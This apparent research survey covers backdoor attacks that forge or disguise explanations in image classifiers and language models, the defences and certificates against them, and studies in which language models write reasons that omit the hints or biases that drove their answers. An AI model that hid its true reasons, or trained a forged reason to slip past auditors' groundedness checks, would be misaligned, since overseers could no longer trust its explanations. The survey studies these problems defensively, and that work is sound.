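Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM are a poor pair for a cross-check. Both build their maps from the same kind of late-layer pattern, so an attack on one partly carries over to the other. Pairing either with the gradient works much better, unless the attacker has prepared for both methods.

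The last column shows that an attacker can forge the explanations from all three methods at once. When the researchers did this for the redirecting and disguising attacks, the label changes still succeeded every time. The disguise was weaker for one method, at a distance of 0.76. All the accuracies in this experiment are whole percentages, and some are well above the original model's, which suggests a small test sample.

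Noppel and colleagues still consider combining methods promising, because an attacker would probably need too much computing power to prepare for every method an analyst might choose. A provider could keep its choice of method secret or pick one at random for each check. But the table covers only forged patterns, so it does not show whether a second method would reveal the trigger in a disguising attack.

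Adding random noise to the images was not a useful defense, because the model's accuracy on clean images began to fall at about a tenth of the noise needed to disrupt the redirecting backdoor. Averaging the explanations of fifty noisy copies of each image weakened the forgery slightly, but the attack recovered once the researchers included the averaging in its training.

### Replacing the normalisation layers

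The next defence changes the model itself. Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, looked for the parts of the network where these attacks leave their mark. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network on a similar scale. Each layer works on channels, and each channel records where one learned pattern appears in the image. If $z$ is a value in a channel, the layer outputs

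$$\gamma\,\frac{z-\hat\mu}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta.$$

The mean $\hat\mu$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2$ are running averages saved during training, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The network also learns a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ for each channel. An attacker who fine-tunes the model can change $\gamma$ and $\beta$, for instance to amplify a channel that responds to the trigger.

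Kadir and colleagues compared 36 attacked models with the originals, layer by layer. When the normalisation layers' parameters, $\gamma$ and $\beta$, were trainable, the other layers changed less than when the researchers froze those parameters or removed the normalisation layers. They concluded that $\gamma$ and $\beta$ absorb part of the attack.

Their defence discards the saved and learned numbers when the model is in use. It calculates a new mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ for each channel $c$ from the current batch of images, and outputs

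$$\frac{z-\mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\epsilon}}.$$

No channel can then keep an unusual scale or shift that the attacker gave it. The provider doesn't need to retrain the model or know what the trigger looks like.

The researchers rebuilt all three attacks on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs. Before the defence, the two label-changing attacks always succeeded. The table shows the results for images with the trigger after the defence, for attacks trained with the mean squared error.

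| Explanation method | Attack | CIFAR-10: attack success rate | CIFAR-10: correct labels | Traffic signs: attack success rate | Traffic signs: correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Redirecting | 4% | 75% | 0% | 95% |
| Gradient | Disguising | 3% | 41% | 57% | 25% |
| Grad-CAM | Redirecting | 1% | 84% | 0% | 95% |
| Grad-CAM | Disguising | 0% | 83% | 0% | 95% |
| Relevance-CAM | Redirecting | 1% | 85% | 0% | 95% or slightly less |
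| Relevance-CAM | Disguising | 1% | 89% | 0% | 95% |

For Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, the defence nearly eliminated the attacks and restored the explanations and most of the correct labels. Under the redirecting attack on CIFAR-10, the average error of the Grad-CAM maps fell from 0.35 to 0.04. Under the disguising attack, there was little to repair because the maps were already close to the unmanipulated ones.

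The results for the gradient are much worse. The disguising attack on traffic signs still succeeded 57% of the time, although the researchers report an overall reduction of about 99% in their summary. On CIFAR-10 the attack's success rate fell to 3%, but the model labelled only 41% of the images correctly, so most still got a wrong label, though rarely the one the attacker wanted. In the explanation-only attack on traffic signs, the defence lowered the share of correct labels from 80% to 10%. A low attack success rate therefore doesn't prove that a model is working again.

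The defence can also distort the explanations of clean images. In the redirecting attack trained with structural similarity, the distance between the clean gradient maps and the originals rose from 0.22 before the defence to 0.40 after it. Kadir and colleagues attribute this to the general instability of gradient explanations. A provider that relies on gradient explanations would still need another defence.

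Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images stayed at 91% in the explanation-only tests. The main results for the label-changing attacks do not include clean accuracy, which a provider would need to know before applying the defence to every input.

Batch size also matters, because the defence calculates its averages from the images processed together. The researchers recommend batches of more than five images, although a test with single images still gave good results. The same image can get a slightly different output depending on the other images in its batch, which would be a problem for a hospital or court that has to reproduce a decision exactly.

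They compared their method with training on a rounded version of the network's kinked function, the kind of smoothing Dombrowski and colleagues used to protect explanations from altered images. All three backdoor attacks still worked. This is less surprising because Noppel and colleagues themselves use a rounded function while training their backdoors, then switch back to the original.

### What a prepared attacker could do

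An attacker who expects the normalisation defence could try to place the backdoor elsewhere in the network. Kadir and colleagues attacked models without normalisation layers and models in which the layers' learned parameters were frozen. The label-changing attacks succeeded in 86% to 100% of cases, so leaving the layers out does not prevent them, and it removes the part of the model that the defence replaces. A buyer can avoid receiving a model without these layers by specifying the architecture in advance.

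If the buyer insists on normalisation layers, the attacker could fine-tune only the other weights. The researchers argue that this would create a mismatch between those weights and the saved averages, and that the resulting drop in accuracy on clean images would reveal the attack. Their argument applies to the training methods they tried, but an attacker could also include the replacement layers in the training objective, much as Noppel and colleagues included averaged explanations. Noppel says it is an open question how well the defence works against an attacker who anticipates it.

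### Removing the backdoor

A provider could instead try to remove the backdoor permanently. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) describes a well-known method that first removes neurons (the network's computing units) that are mostly inactive on clean inputs. It then trains the remaining network on clean data to recover lost accuracy. In the original tests, this completely disabled most of the backdoors designed to produce a particular label.

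Pruning works best when a few neurons respond strongly to the trigger and do little else, but the extra explanation term could spread an explanation-aware backdoor across neurons that the model also needs for clean images. Noppel, whose thesis was examined in April 2026, writes that it is still unclear whether fine-pruning removes such attacks. The thesis mentions earlier tests in which Fang and Choromanska tried fine-pruning and three other general defences on backdoors that changed only the explanation, and not all of the defences worked.

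Defenses against ordinary backdoors do not always work. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) presents a backdoor in pretrained vision encoders, which turn images into features for other models to use. Fine-pruning reduced the attack's success without eliminating it. In one case, pruning lowered the success rate to 20% but also cut accuracy on clean images from 92% to 61%. Two detection tools missed the backdoor in all but one model, and flagged that one for the wrong classes.

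Other new methods use a model's outputs and internal activity instead of its heat maps. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) retrains the model with a penalty on internal changes that move an image in the trigger's direction. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) identifies the label the backdoor produces, then weakens the model's tendency to choose it and prunes the channels most closely linked to it.

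A disguised heat map would not directly mislead either method. The second method seems especially relevant to the label-changing attacks, which send every triggered input to one label, but an explanation-only attack has no such label for it to find. A provider that tries any of these methods on an explanation-aware backdoor should measure the explanations as well as the labels, because removing the false label might not remove the false explanation.

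## Language models that give a label and a written reason

In the image backdoors, the attacker trained a network so that a separate program would draw a false heat map for it. A language model writes both the label and the reason itself. Companies use such models to moderate comments, route customer messages and sort documents, and reviewers can read the reason before they accept the label. But a model can write a sensible reason that leaves out whatever led to the label.

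Researchers often rely on these reasons anyway. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. They estimate that 217 of the papers depend on this reasoning being a true account of how the model decides. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 do.

### Biased answers without an attacker

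Fairwashing normally requires a provider who picks a false reason, but Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a language model can mislead readers in the same way without anyone intending it. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example multiple-choice questions, with the options reordered so that the correct answer always had the same letter, such as B. The models often chose that letter on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, the models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

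Barez and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that reached 4 through an intermediate value of 0.8. An analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen 0.8 so that the derivation would end at 4.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. They added hints to the questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, and checked that the models used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

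*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 openly available reasoning models. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and Young counted only the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to that answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. When the hint claimed that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation, the models acknowledged it in 35.5% of cases.

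These rates depend heavily on how researchers count. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its rate in 2025, and Young suggests that more explicit hints and a more generous judge are two of the causes. For hints that cited an expert, the rate was 97.3% with one of Young's classifiers and 53.9% with another. The first counted any matching phrase, such as a mention of the professor, while the second checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In a companion paper, Young (2026) concludes that faithfulness measured in this way is not an objective property of a model.

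A customer may see the final answer but not the reasoning before it. Young searched both for keywords and found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. Some answers may omit the hint because they are short, but their readers still don't learn about it.

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models in December 2025 and found they mentioned a hint in 20.7% of trials. GPT-5.2 did so in 2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48.5%. These figures look worse than Young's partly because they include trials in which the model ignored the hint and had little reason to mention it. When Mehta asked afterwards whether the models had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time. That doesn't prove they had noticed at the time, since by asking, Mehta told them what to look for.

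Ordering the models to report hints raised the reporting rate to 100% but lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points. In trials without a hint, the models still reported a hint 68.2% of the time. This last figure may be too high because Mehta detected reports by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", which would also match a reply that there was no hint.

### Loan decisions that turn on an unmentioned fact

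Besides artificial hints, language models also leave real features of an application out of their reasons. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. A language model first read a few applications and proposed features that might matter, such as gender or a formal writing style. The researchers then produced two versions of each application that differed in one feature and compared the decisions. They call a feature an unverbalized bias if it shifts decisions in one direction more than chance would explain and the model cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flips.

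Claude Sonnet 4 refused one loan application and approved another with identical finances that differed only in a sentence about religion. In the refusal, it said the applicant's debt was too high, and in the approval, it said good credit outweighed the debt. Across 2,500 applications, it approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

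Each reason looks acceptable alone, and the problem is visible only when the two are compared. The same is true of Le Merrer and Trédan's incoherent pairs, except that the provider in their scenario invents the false reasons on purpose.

All the gender biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found favoured women, and all the racial ones favoured the minority group. Most were small, and the 95% confidence interval includes zero for a third of the biases they detected. To check the method, they planted 40 biases by secretly instructing a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants without saying so. The method found 34 of them. It can find only features that have been proposed for testing, and the researchers leave users to decide whether a feature is a legitimate reason.

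Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a reason can omit a hint and still be faithful. A few sentences that compress a computation spread over the whole network will always leave something out. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that fails the hint test passes other tests of faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) judges explanations by whether they help other models predict what the first model will do. By this measure, about 7% of explanations from frontier models and about 15% of those from two small models were highly misleading.

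The objection is a good one for anyone predicting a model's usual behaviour, but it helps a refused applicant much less. If religion changed the decision, a reason that lists only debt and income omits the one fact that would support a complaint, even if debt and income also mattered.

### What a backdoored model writes

With a backdoor, there is also an attacker who wants the model to give a particular wrong label. In *When Backdoors Speak*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in language models and prompted the models to explain their labels. The attack changed only the label and did not train the models to write a particular reason.

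One film review called a movie "unflinchingly bleak and desperate". Without the trigger, a meaningless pair of symbols, the model labelled the review negative and cited the words "bleak" and "desperate". With the trigger, it labelled the review positive and gave a different reason each time the researchers asked. It wrote that the film must be thought-provoking, that "unflinchingly" is a positive word, or that the trigger itself sounds positive.

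About 17% of the explanations for triggered inputs named the trigger as the cause. GPT-4o graded the explanations from 1 to 5. For film reviews with a one-word trigger, the average grade fell from 4.48 to 2.01 for relevance and from 4.07 to 2.16 for clarity. In the sentiment tasks, repeated explanations of the same input also varied more for triggered inputs than for clean ones. When the model explained a triggered input, it attended less to the review and more to the words it had just written.

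GPT-4o told the two kinds of explanation apart with 97.5% accuracy after seeing five examples. An auditor who has never seen the attack would have no triggered explanations to use as examples, although Ge and colleagues report that their detector also works on other triggers and datasets. The test also compares triggered reviews with clean ones, which the attacked model nearly always labelled correctly. A model that had not been attacked might write an equally poor explanation for an ordinary mistake, so a poor explanation may show only that the label is wrong.

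### Groundedness Drift

Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, built a check that needs no examples of the attack. Their auditor can send the model queries but can't see inside it, and has 256 clean inputs from the same task. For each new input, the auditor asks for a label and a one-sentence summary of the reason, then measures how far the summary rests on the input text. The score, called Groundedness Drift, is

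$$D=1-\max\{G_{\text{lex}},\,G_{\text{tfidf}}\}.$$

$G_{\text{lex}}$ is the share of the summary's content words that also occur in the input, leaving out common words such as "the". $G_{\text{tfidf}}$ is the highest similarity between the summary and any clause of the input, with rare words given more weight. A score of 0 means the summary draws entirely on the input, and a score of 1 means the two have no words in common.

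In an invented example, a backdoor changes the label of the review "The plot drags and the jokes fall flat" to positive when the review contains an extra trigger word. The table gives every content word the same weight to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Clean review | Review with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Negative | Positive |
| Summary | The plot drags and the jokes are stale. | The jokes are warm, charming and clever. |
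| Content words found in the review | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Similarity to the review's only clause | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Groundedness Drift | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The auditor sets a separate threshold for each label, using the clean inputs that the model gave that label. If 95% of the clean reviews labelled positive score 0.60 or less, the auditor sends the triggered review to a person.

The trigger forces the label but supplies no reason for it, so the model makes one up. A check that only tests whether the summary fits the label would miss the attack, because "warm, charming and clever" is a fine reason for a positive label. *Chain-of-Scrutiny* (2024) proposed roughly this kind of check, which prompts the model to reason through the input and looks for a conflict between the reasoning and the original answer. Liu and Zou adapted it to their classifiers, and between 42% and 100% of the attacks evaded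 it. They note that it was designed for a different setting, in which the auditor has little or no calibration data.

### When the attacker changes only the label

Liu and Zou tested Groundedness Drift on two language models with about seven billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They used five datasets, two of film reviews and one each of question types, toxic comments and news topics. The four kinds of trigger were odd words, a fixed sentence, a pair of rare words and a natural-sounding sentence. The backdoored models still labelled 84% to 97% of clean inputs correctly, and the trigger produced the attacker's label at least 98.7% of the time.

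They report the results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 37 of the 40 combinations of model, dataset and trigger, the AUROC was at least 0.98, and at most 2% of triggered inputs both received the attacker's label and passed the check. The false-positive rate never exceeded 3.7%.

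All three weaker results came from Qwen on AG News, a collection of news articles sorted into four topics. Two were still good, with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.97. The third, which used the natural-sounding sentence as the trigger, had an AUROC of 0.75, and half of the attacks went undetected. The same trigger on the same articles gave an AUROC of 0.996 with Mistral, so Liu and Zou attribute the third result to the way Qwen writes its summaries.

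More queries can help with such cases. In one training run, the researchers sampled five summaries for each article and averaged their scores, and 24% of the natural-sounding attacks passed, with a false-positive rate of 7%.

### When the attacker also trains the reason

Liu and Zou then trained Qwen on AG News to give the attacker's label together with a summary that seems to be based on the article. This is a joint attack of the redirecting kind, because the summary of the untouched article would have supported a different topic. They kept the model, dataset, kinds of trigger and check the same, so the comparison shows what the attacker gains by also forging the reason.

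| Trigger | AUROC, label attacked | AUROC, label and reason attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Odd words | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Pair of rare words | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Natural-sounding sentence | 0.75 | 0.48 |

The check did no better than guessing, and for the fixed sentence it did clearly worse. An AUROC of 0.37 means that triggered articles usually had better-grounded summaries than clean ones. At a 10% false-positive rate, between 69% and 92% of the attacks passed. Sending a random tenth of all articles to a reviewer would let 90% of the attacks pass.

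In the invented review, the attacker has to do very little. If the model writes "The plot and jokes are clever" instead, two of the three content words occur in the review, so the drift falls to 0.33. The summary passes easily, even though the review complains about both the plot and the jokes.

This evidence comes from one dataset and one model, and the check was weakest on that combination even before anyone forged the reasons. Liu and Zou chose news articles because the evidence for a topic is spread through the text, which makes a fluent trigger sentence look plausible. The attack may be harder on short film reviews, but they did not test that.

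### Asking the model to check its own evidence

For inputs that pass the first check, Liu and Zou propose a second one called Unsupported Groundedness. The auditor asks the model for a label and up to two exact quotes from the input that support it. It discards any quote that does not occur in the text, then asks the same model to label several pieces of the input separately:

- each quote alone, and the quotes together
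- the input with the quotes removed
- up to five parts of the input, such as the title, the first sentence and sections of the body

The auditor computes two scores from the answers. The support score is the share of quotes that receive the most common rival label, minus the share that receive the original label. The document score is the share of the remaining tests that count against the original label. A test on part of the article or on the combined quotes counts against the label if the model gives that text a different one. The test on the shortened article counts against the label if it stays the same, because the quotes then made no difference.

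Suppose a report on a football final contains a trigger sentence that makes the model label the report "science". The table gives invented answers for two sets of quotes.

| What the model reads | Quotes without the trigger | One quote with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| First quote | Sports | Sports |
| Second quote | Sports | Science |
| Both quotes | Sports | Science |
| Article without the quotes | Science | Sports |
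| Five parts of the article | Four sports, one science | Four sports, one science |
| Support score | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Document score | 6 of 7 = 0.86 | 4 of 7 = 0.57 |

The auditor compares each score with those of clean articles that received the same label, and flags the input if either score is unusually high. In the first column, nearly every result indicates a problem. In the second, the model has quoted the trigger, and three of the four tests of the quotes show no problem. The first quote and four of the five parts of the article still count against the label, but both scores are much lower.

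In the experiment, the second check raised the AUROC to between 0.63 and 0.67, but 46% to 63% of the attacks still passed at a 10% false-positive rate, and 43% to 51% passed at 20%. At least half of the attacks with valid quotes got through, so malformed quotes were not the main reason attacks passed.

The check also needs many queries, up to 12 per input. A clean article took about nine on average, so in ordinary use most of the queries would go to harmless inputs. Liu and Zou recommend using the check to choose which risky inputs a person should review, and consider it too weak to block attacks automatically.

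### Grounded, supporting, causing

Liu and Zou distinguish three levels at which an auditor can test a written reason. The first is whether the reason is grounded in the input, meaning that it refers to things the text contains. The second is whether that text supports the label, and the third is whether the text caused the model to give the label. They found a strong signal at the first level when the attacker had not altered the reason, and a partial signal at the second. They call the third an open problem.

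A reason can pass one level and fail the next. "The plot and jokes are clever" is grounded in the review, but the review doesn't support it. Suppose the football report also mentions a new camera that helps the referee. A quote about the camera would be grounded and would partly support the label "science", but the trigger would still be the cause of that label.

The main weakness of Unsupported Groundedness is that it tests the second level by asking the compromised model. The attacker trained that model to treat the trigger as decisive evidence, so whenever a quote contains the trigger, the model confirms the attacker's label and the auditor counts the answer as support. The quote does contain the true cause of the label, but the auditor can't tell from the test that this cause is illegitimate.

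An independent model would not share the backdoor and would probably label the trigger sentence by its ordinary meaning. Liu and Zou mention this option but avoid it because of the cost and because they assume the auditor has only the suspect model and a small set of clean data. A second model could show whether the quotes support the label, but it could not settle the question at the third level, because its response to a quote doesn't show what influenced the first model.

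To learn what caused an output, an auditor has to change the input and run the suspect model again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with models that had no backdoor. In one question about which film's director had died later, a model's stated reason for ruling out a film was that the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence mentioning the death, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length in the same place did not change the choice.

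The results over many such questions were mixed. Rastogi tested three models on questions with four options. When only one of the two added sentences changed a model's choice, it was the sentence with the missing fact 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant one. The difference was not statistically significant for three other models, or for the first three when they had six options. The clearest finding was that an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when it was added to the option the model had criticised than when it was added to one the model had not mentioned. An auditor who adds the missing fact and sees the choice change could therefore mistake the effect of editing that option for the effect of the fact.

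A simpler test found more problems. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the model said a fact was missing when the profile contained it. Those reasons fail at the first level, and a plain text search can find them.

Larger models may be better at naming the causes of their labels. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own label would change, then checked whether it did. The success rate rose 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. But Young found no strong link between a model's size and how often it acknowledged a hint, so the two tests may measure different abilities.

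The models in that study were not trained to hide anything. A backdoored model could suggest an edit that leaves the trigger in place, and the label would probably stay the same when the auditor made that edit. The auditor would know the stated reason was wrong, but would still have to find the trigger without the model's help.

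## Why a check for one kind of attack can miss or help the other

Many defences try to make explanations stable, so that a small change to the input cannot change the explanation much. Noppel and Wressnegger show that no version of stability works against every attacker, and that a version chosen to stop one kind of attack can make another kind easier.

### Three stability requirements

Let $F(x)$ be the label a system gives to input $x$, and $h(x)$ its explanation. Let $d$ be the distance between an input $x$ and an altered input $\tilde x$, and $D$ the distance between their explanations. Two inputs are neighbours if $d\le\delta$.

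A defender who expects attacks that keep the output can require similar explanations for neighbours with the same label:

$$d\le\delta\ \text{ and }\ F(x)=F(\tilde x)\quad\Rightarrow\quad D\le\varepsilon.$$

This requirement, called same-label stability, leaves out neighbours with different labels because a different label may need a different explanation. In a joint attack the label changes, so the requirement doesn't apply and any explanation passes.

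The defender can extend the requirement to all neighbours by dropping the condition on the label:

$$d\le\delta\quad\Rightarrow\quad D\le\varepsilon.$$

This full stability does restrict a redirecting attacker. If the attacker wants to show an explanation $r$, the triangle inequality keeps the displayed explanation at least $D(h(x),r)-\varepsilon$ away from $r$. But full stability also helps a disguising attacker, because it keeps the explanation within $\varepsilon$ of the original. Any small alteration that changes the label therefore also achieves the disguise, even if it comes from an ordinary attack that ignores the explanation.

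Some researchers instead require $D$ to be at most a fixed multiple $K$ of the distance between the inputs. For neighbours this gives $D\le K\delta$, which is full stability with $\varepsilon=K\delta$, so this limit also helps the disguising attacker.

To stop the disguise, a defender can require the explanation to move whenever the label flips:

$$d\le\delta\ \text{ and }\ F(x)\ne F(\tilde x)\quad\Rightarrow\quad D\ge\eta.$$

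Requiring flips to be visible helps an untargeted redirecting attacker, who now gets an explanation at least $\eta$ away from the honest one without effort. It doesn't hinder a targeted attacker if the chosen explanation is further than $\eta$ from the honest one.

The defender also cannot always combine full stability with visible flips. If $\eta$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, two neighbours with different labels would need explanations that are both closer than $\varepsilon$ and further apart than $\eta$. The two requirements are therefore compatible only where no neighbour has a different label. This cannot hold everywhere when inputs vary continuously, because a series of small steps from an approved application to a refused one must cross the boundary at some step.

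Visible flips also cause a problem for honest users, because two nearly identical applicants on either side of the approval threshold would have to receive very different reasons.

Noppel's 2026 thesis still lists the extent of these conflicts as an open question. One way to reduce them is to make the label harder to change, since full stability does no harm where an attacker can't flip the label. Noppel found, to his surprise, that ordinary adversarial training, which ignores explanations, was enough to make Grad-CAM heat maps robust.

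### Two flagging rules and three attacks

The conflict also appears in practical checks. Suppose a hospital's model labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia", and its heat map puts 60% of the heat on the left lung, 20% on the right lung, 10% on the heart and 10% on the background. Three attackers each alter this image slightly. As in the loan example, the numbers are invented, and we measure the distance between two heat maps by adding up the differences in percentage points.

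The stability rule flags a pair of clean and attacked images if the distance is above 30. The flip rule flags a pair if the label has changed and the distance is 30 or less.

| Attack | New label | Left lung | Right lung | Heart | Background | Distance | Stability rule | Flip rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | Pneumonia | 10 | 15 | 15 | 60 | 110 | Flags it | Misses it |
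| Disguising | Healthy | 58 | 21 | 11 | 10 | 4 | Misses it | Flags it |
| Redirecting | Healthy | 15 | 65 | 10 | 10 | 90 | Flags it | Misses it |

If the hospital limited the stability rule to pairs with the same label, the rule would also miss the redirecting attack.

Running both rules catches all three attacks, but only because together they flag every change of label, whatever the heat map looks like. The hospital could catch joint attacks just as well by comparing the two labels and ignoring the heat maps. This comparison would also flag harmless changes to images near the boundary between the labels.

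The hospital could reduce these false alarms by lowering the flip rule's threshold to 10, but then an attacker could change the label and move ten points of heat from the left lung to the right, producing a distance of 20, which passes both rules.

Both rules also need the clean image, which the hospital normally doesn't have. Smoothing the submitted image to make a substitute may itself change the heat map.

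### Why neither rule finds fairwashing

A provider that fairwashes a decision doesn't alter the input, so the clean and submitted applications are identical. The label is therefore the same, the distance is zero, and neither rule flags anything. The fairwashed explanation may be far from the honest one, as in the loan example, but the bank never shows anyone the honest one.

A dishonest bank can satisfy the formal requirements. If it gives every applicant the same innocent list of reasons, its explanations are fully stable, with $\varepsilon=0$. If it uses one list for all refusals and a very different one for all approvals, its explanations have both same-label stability and visible flips. An auditor needs other evidence, such as a surrogate's uneven errors across groups or outputs from a source the bank doesn't control.

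### Regions where the gradient is constant

A flagging rule tests one pair at a time. A certificate is a proof that no change up to a certain size can alter an explanation by more than a stated amount.

The simplest certificate uses the structure of ReLU networks, whose units output zero below a threshold and increase linearly above it. Such a network divides the input space into flat-sided regions, and its gradient is constant within each region. A gradient explanation therefore cannot change until the input leaves its region, so the size of the certificate is the distance to the nearest boundary.

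Take a network with the score $\max(0,\,3x_1+4x_2-5)$ and the input $(3,4)$. The score is 20 and the gradient is $(3,4)$. The only side is the line $3x_1+4x_2=5$, at a distance of

$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{3^2+4^2}}=4.$$

The explanation is therefore the same for every change shorter than 4. Suppose the system refuses any application that scores above 18. A step of 0.5 straight towards the line lowers the score to 17.5 and turns the refusal into an approval, while the explanation stays at $(3,4)$. The certificate is correct, but it helps the attacker by guaranteeing that the explanation will not reveal this change.

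A network with several labels has a separate gradient for each one, so its heat map may still change when the predicted label changes. Noppel and Wressnegger also note that the certificate covers plain gradient explanations but not all other explanation methods.

*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes a certificate by Wicker and colleagues that also covers changes to a model's parameters. The certificate would help a buyer against a backdoor only if the buyer knew that the backdoor-free version of the model lay within the certified range.

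### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and combines the results. Levine, Singla and Feizi used it in 2019 to guarantee how many of a gradient-based method's top-ranked features stay the same. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to single pixels and to any feature attribution method.

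Their procedure draws a heat map for each noisy copy and marks the highest-scoring pixels, for instance the top 30%. If a pixel is in the top group for more than a share $\tau$ of the noise, the procedure certifies it as important. If it is outside the group for more than $\tau$, the procedure certifies it as unimportant, and otherwise it gives no guarantee. The certificate holds for every change to the image shorter than

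$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

The main experiments used $\sigma=0.15$ and $\tau=0.75$, which gives a radius of about 0.10. A change of that length shifts the noisy copies by two thirds of a standard deviation. In the worst case, this lowers a pixel's share from 75% to just above 50%, which is still a majority.

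This radius is small compared with the changes made by attacks on heat maps. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If they run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.10 covers a change of 0.03 to only about 11 of them, whereas Zhang and colleagues let their attack change every value by about that much.

Anani and colleagues tested 12 explanation methods on five classifiers, using 100 ImageNet photographs. The best balance between stability and highlighting the right part of the picture came from RISE, which hides random parts of the image and measures the effect, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network. The procedure could certify almost no pixels in input-level maps from the plain gradient, integrated gradients and two similar methods.

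A high certification rate doesn't make a map useful. When the researchers applied the plain gradient to the last layer of one network, they could certify many pixels, but the map was a nearly constant grid with little information about the picture.

Anani and colleagues designed their certificate for attacks that keep the label, but their proof doesn't depend on the label. The certified pixels therefore keep their status even if the label flips, which helps a disguising attacker, as the constant gradient does.

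Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* that earlier certificates rely on heavily smoothed classifiers and are often too cautious. They instead use sampling to estimate how likely an explanation is to be stable, and their approach works with any feature attribution method. The estimate is useful for judging an explanation under ordinary variation, but it doesn't rule out the rare exceptions an attacker would search for.

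### Tying the explanation to the label

The three requirements conflict because they all compare the displayed explanation with the clean one. Other guarantees avoid the conflict by linking the explanation to the label it is meant to explain.

*FAME* (2026) computes abductive explanations, which are sets of features whose values fix the label, so that no permitted change to the other features can alter it. If the permitted changes to an attacked input include restoring the clean input, an abductive explanation of the wrong label must contain at least one feature that the attacker changed. Otherwise, restoring the clean input would leave every feature in the explanation unchanged, and the clean input would also get the wrong label.

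This guarantee is of little use if the attacker has changed every pixel slightly. The sets can also be too large to read, as *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) shows with a handwritten digit. And one output can have several valid sets, so a provider could cherry-pick among them, as it can among counterfactual explanations. In an example from *FAME*, one feature is enough on its own, and so are two others together.

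Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, prove a stronger guarantee for a special kind of system. The system shows a base model many random subsets of the input's features and takes a majority vote on the label. A feature's score is

$$\alpha_i=\frac{1}{d}\,\Pr\big(\text{vote for the winning label}\mid\text{the subset contains } i\big),$$

where $d$ is now the number of features. An attacker can change the vote only of subsets that contain an altered feature. The extra votes for the wrong label therefore raise the scores of the altered features.

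Suppose a film review has five words and the model votes on each of the ten possible pairs. At first, seven votes are negative and three are positive. An attacker replaces one word, and the model now votes positive on all four pairs that contain the new word. Two of the other six votes were already positive, so the label flips to positive by six votes to four.

The new word scores $\tfrac15\times\tfrac44=0.20$. Any other word occurs in one pair with the new word and three pairs without it. At most two of those three are positive, so the other word scores at most $\tfrac15\times\tfrac34=0.15$. The new word therefore comes first in the explanation.

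For larger inputs, Wang and Jia calculate the minimum number of altered features that must appear among the top-ranked ones if an attacker changes up to a given number of features and flips the label. They say this is the first proven protection against attacks that preserve the explanation, and that earlier theory largely covered attacks that keep the label. The guarantee should also apply to redirecting attacks, because it doesn't depend on whether the rest of the explanation resembles the clean one.

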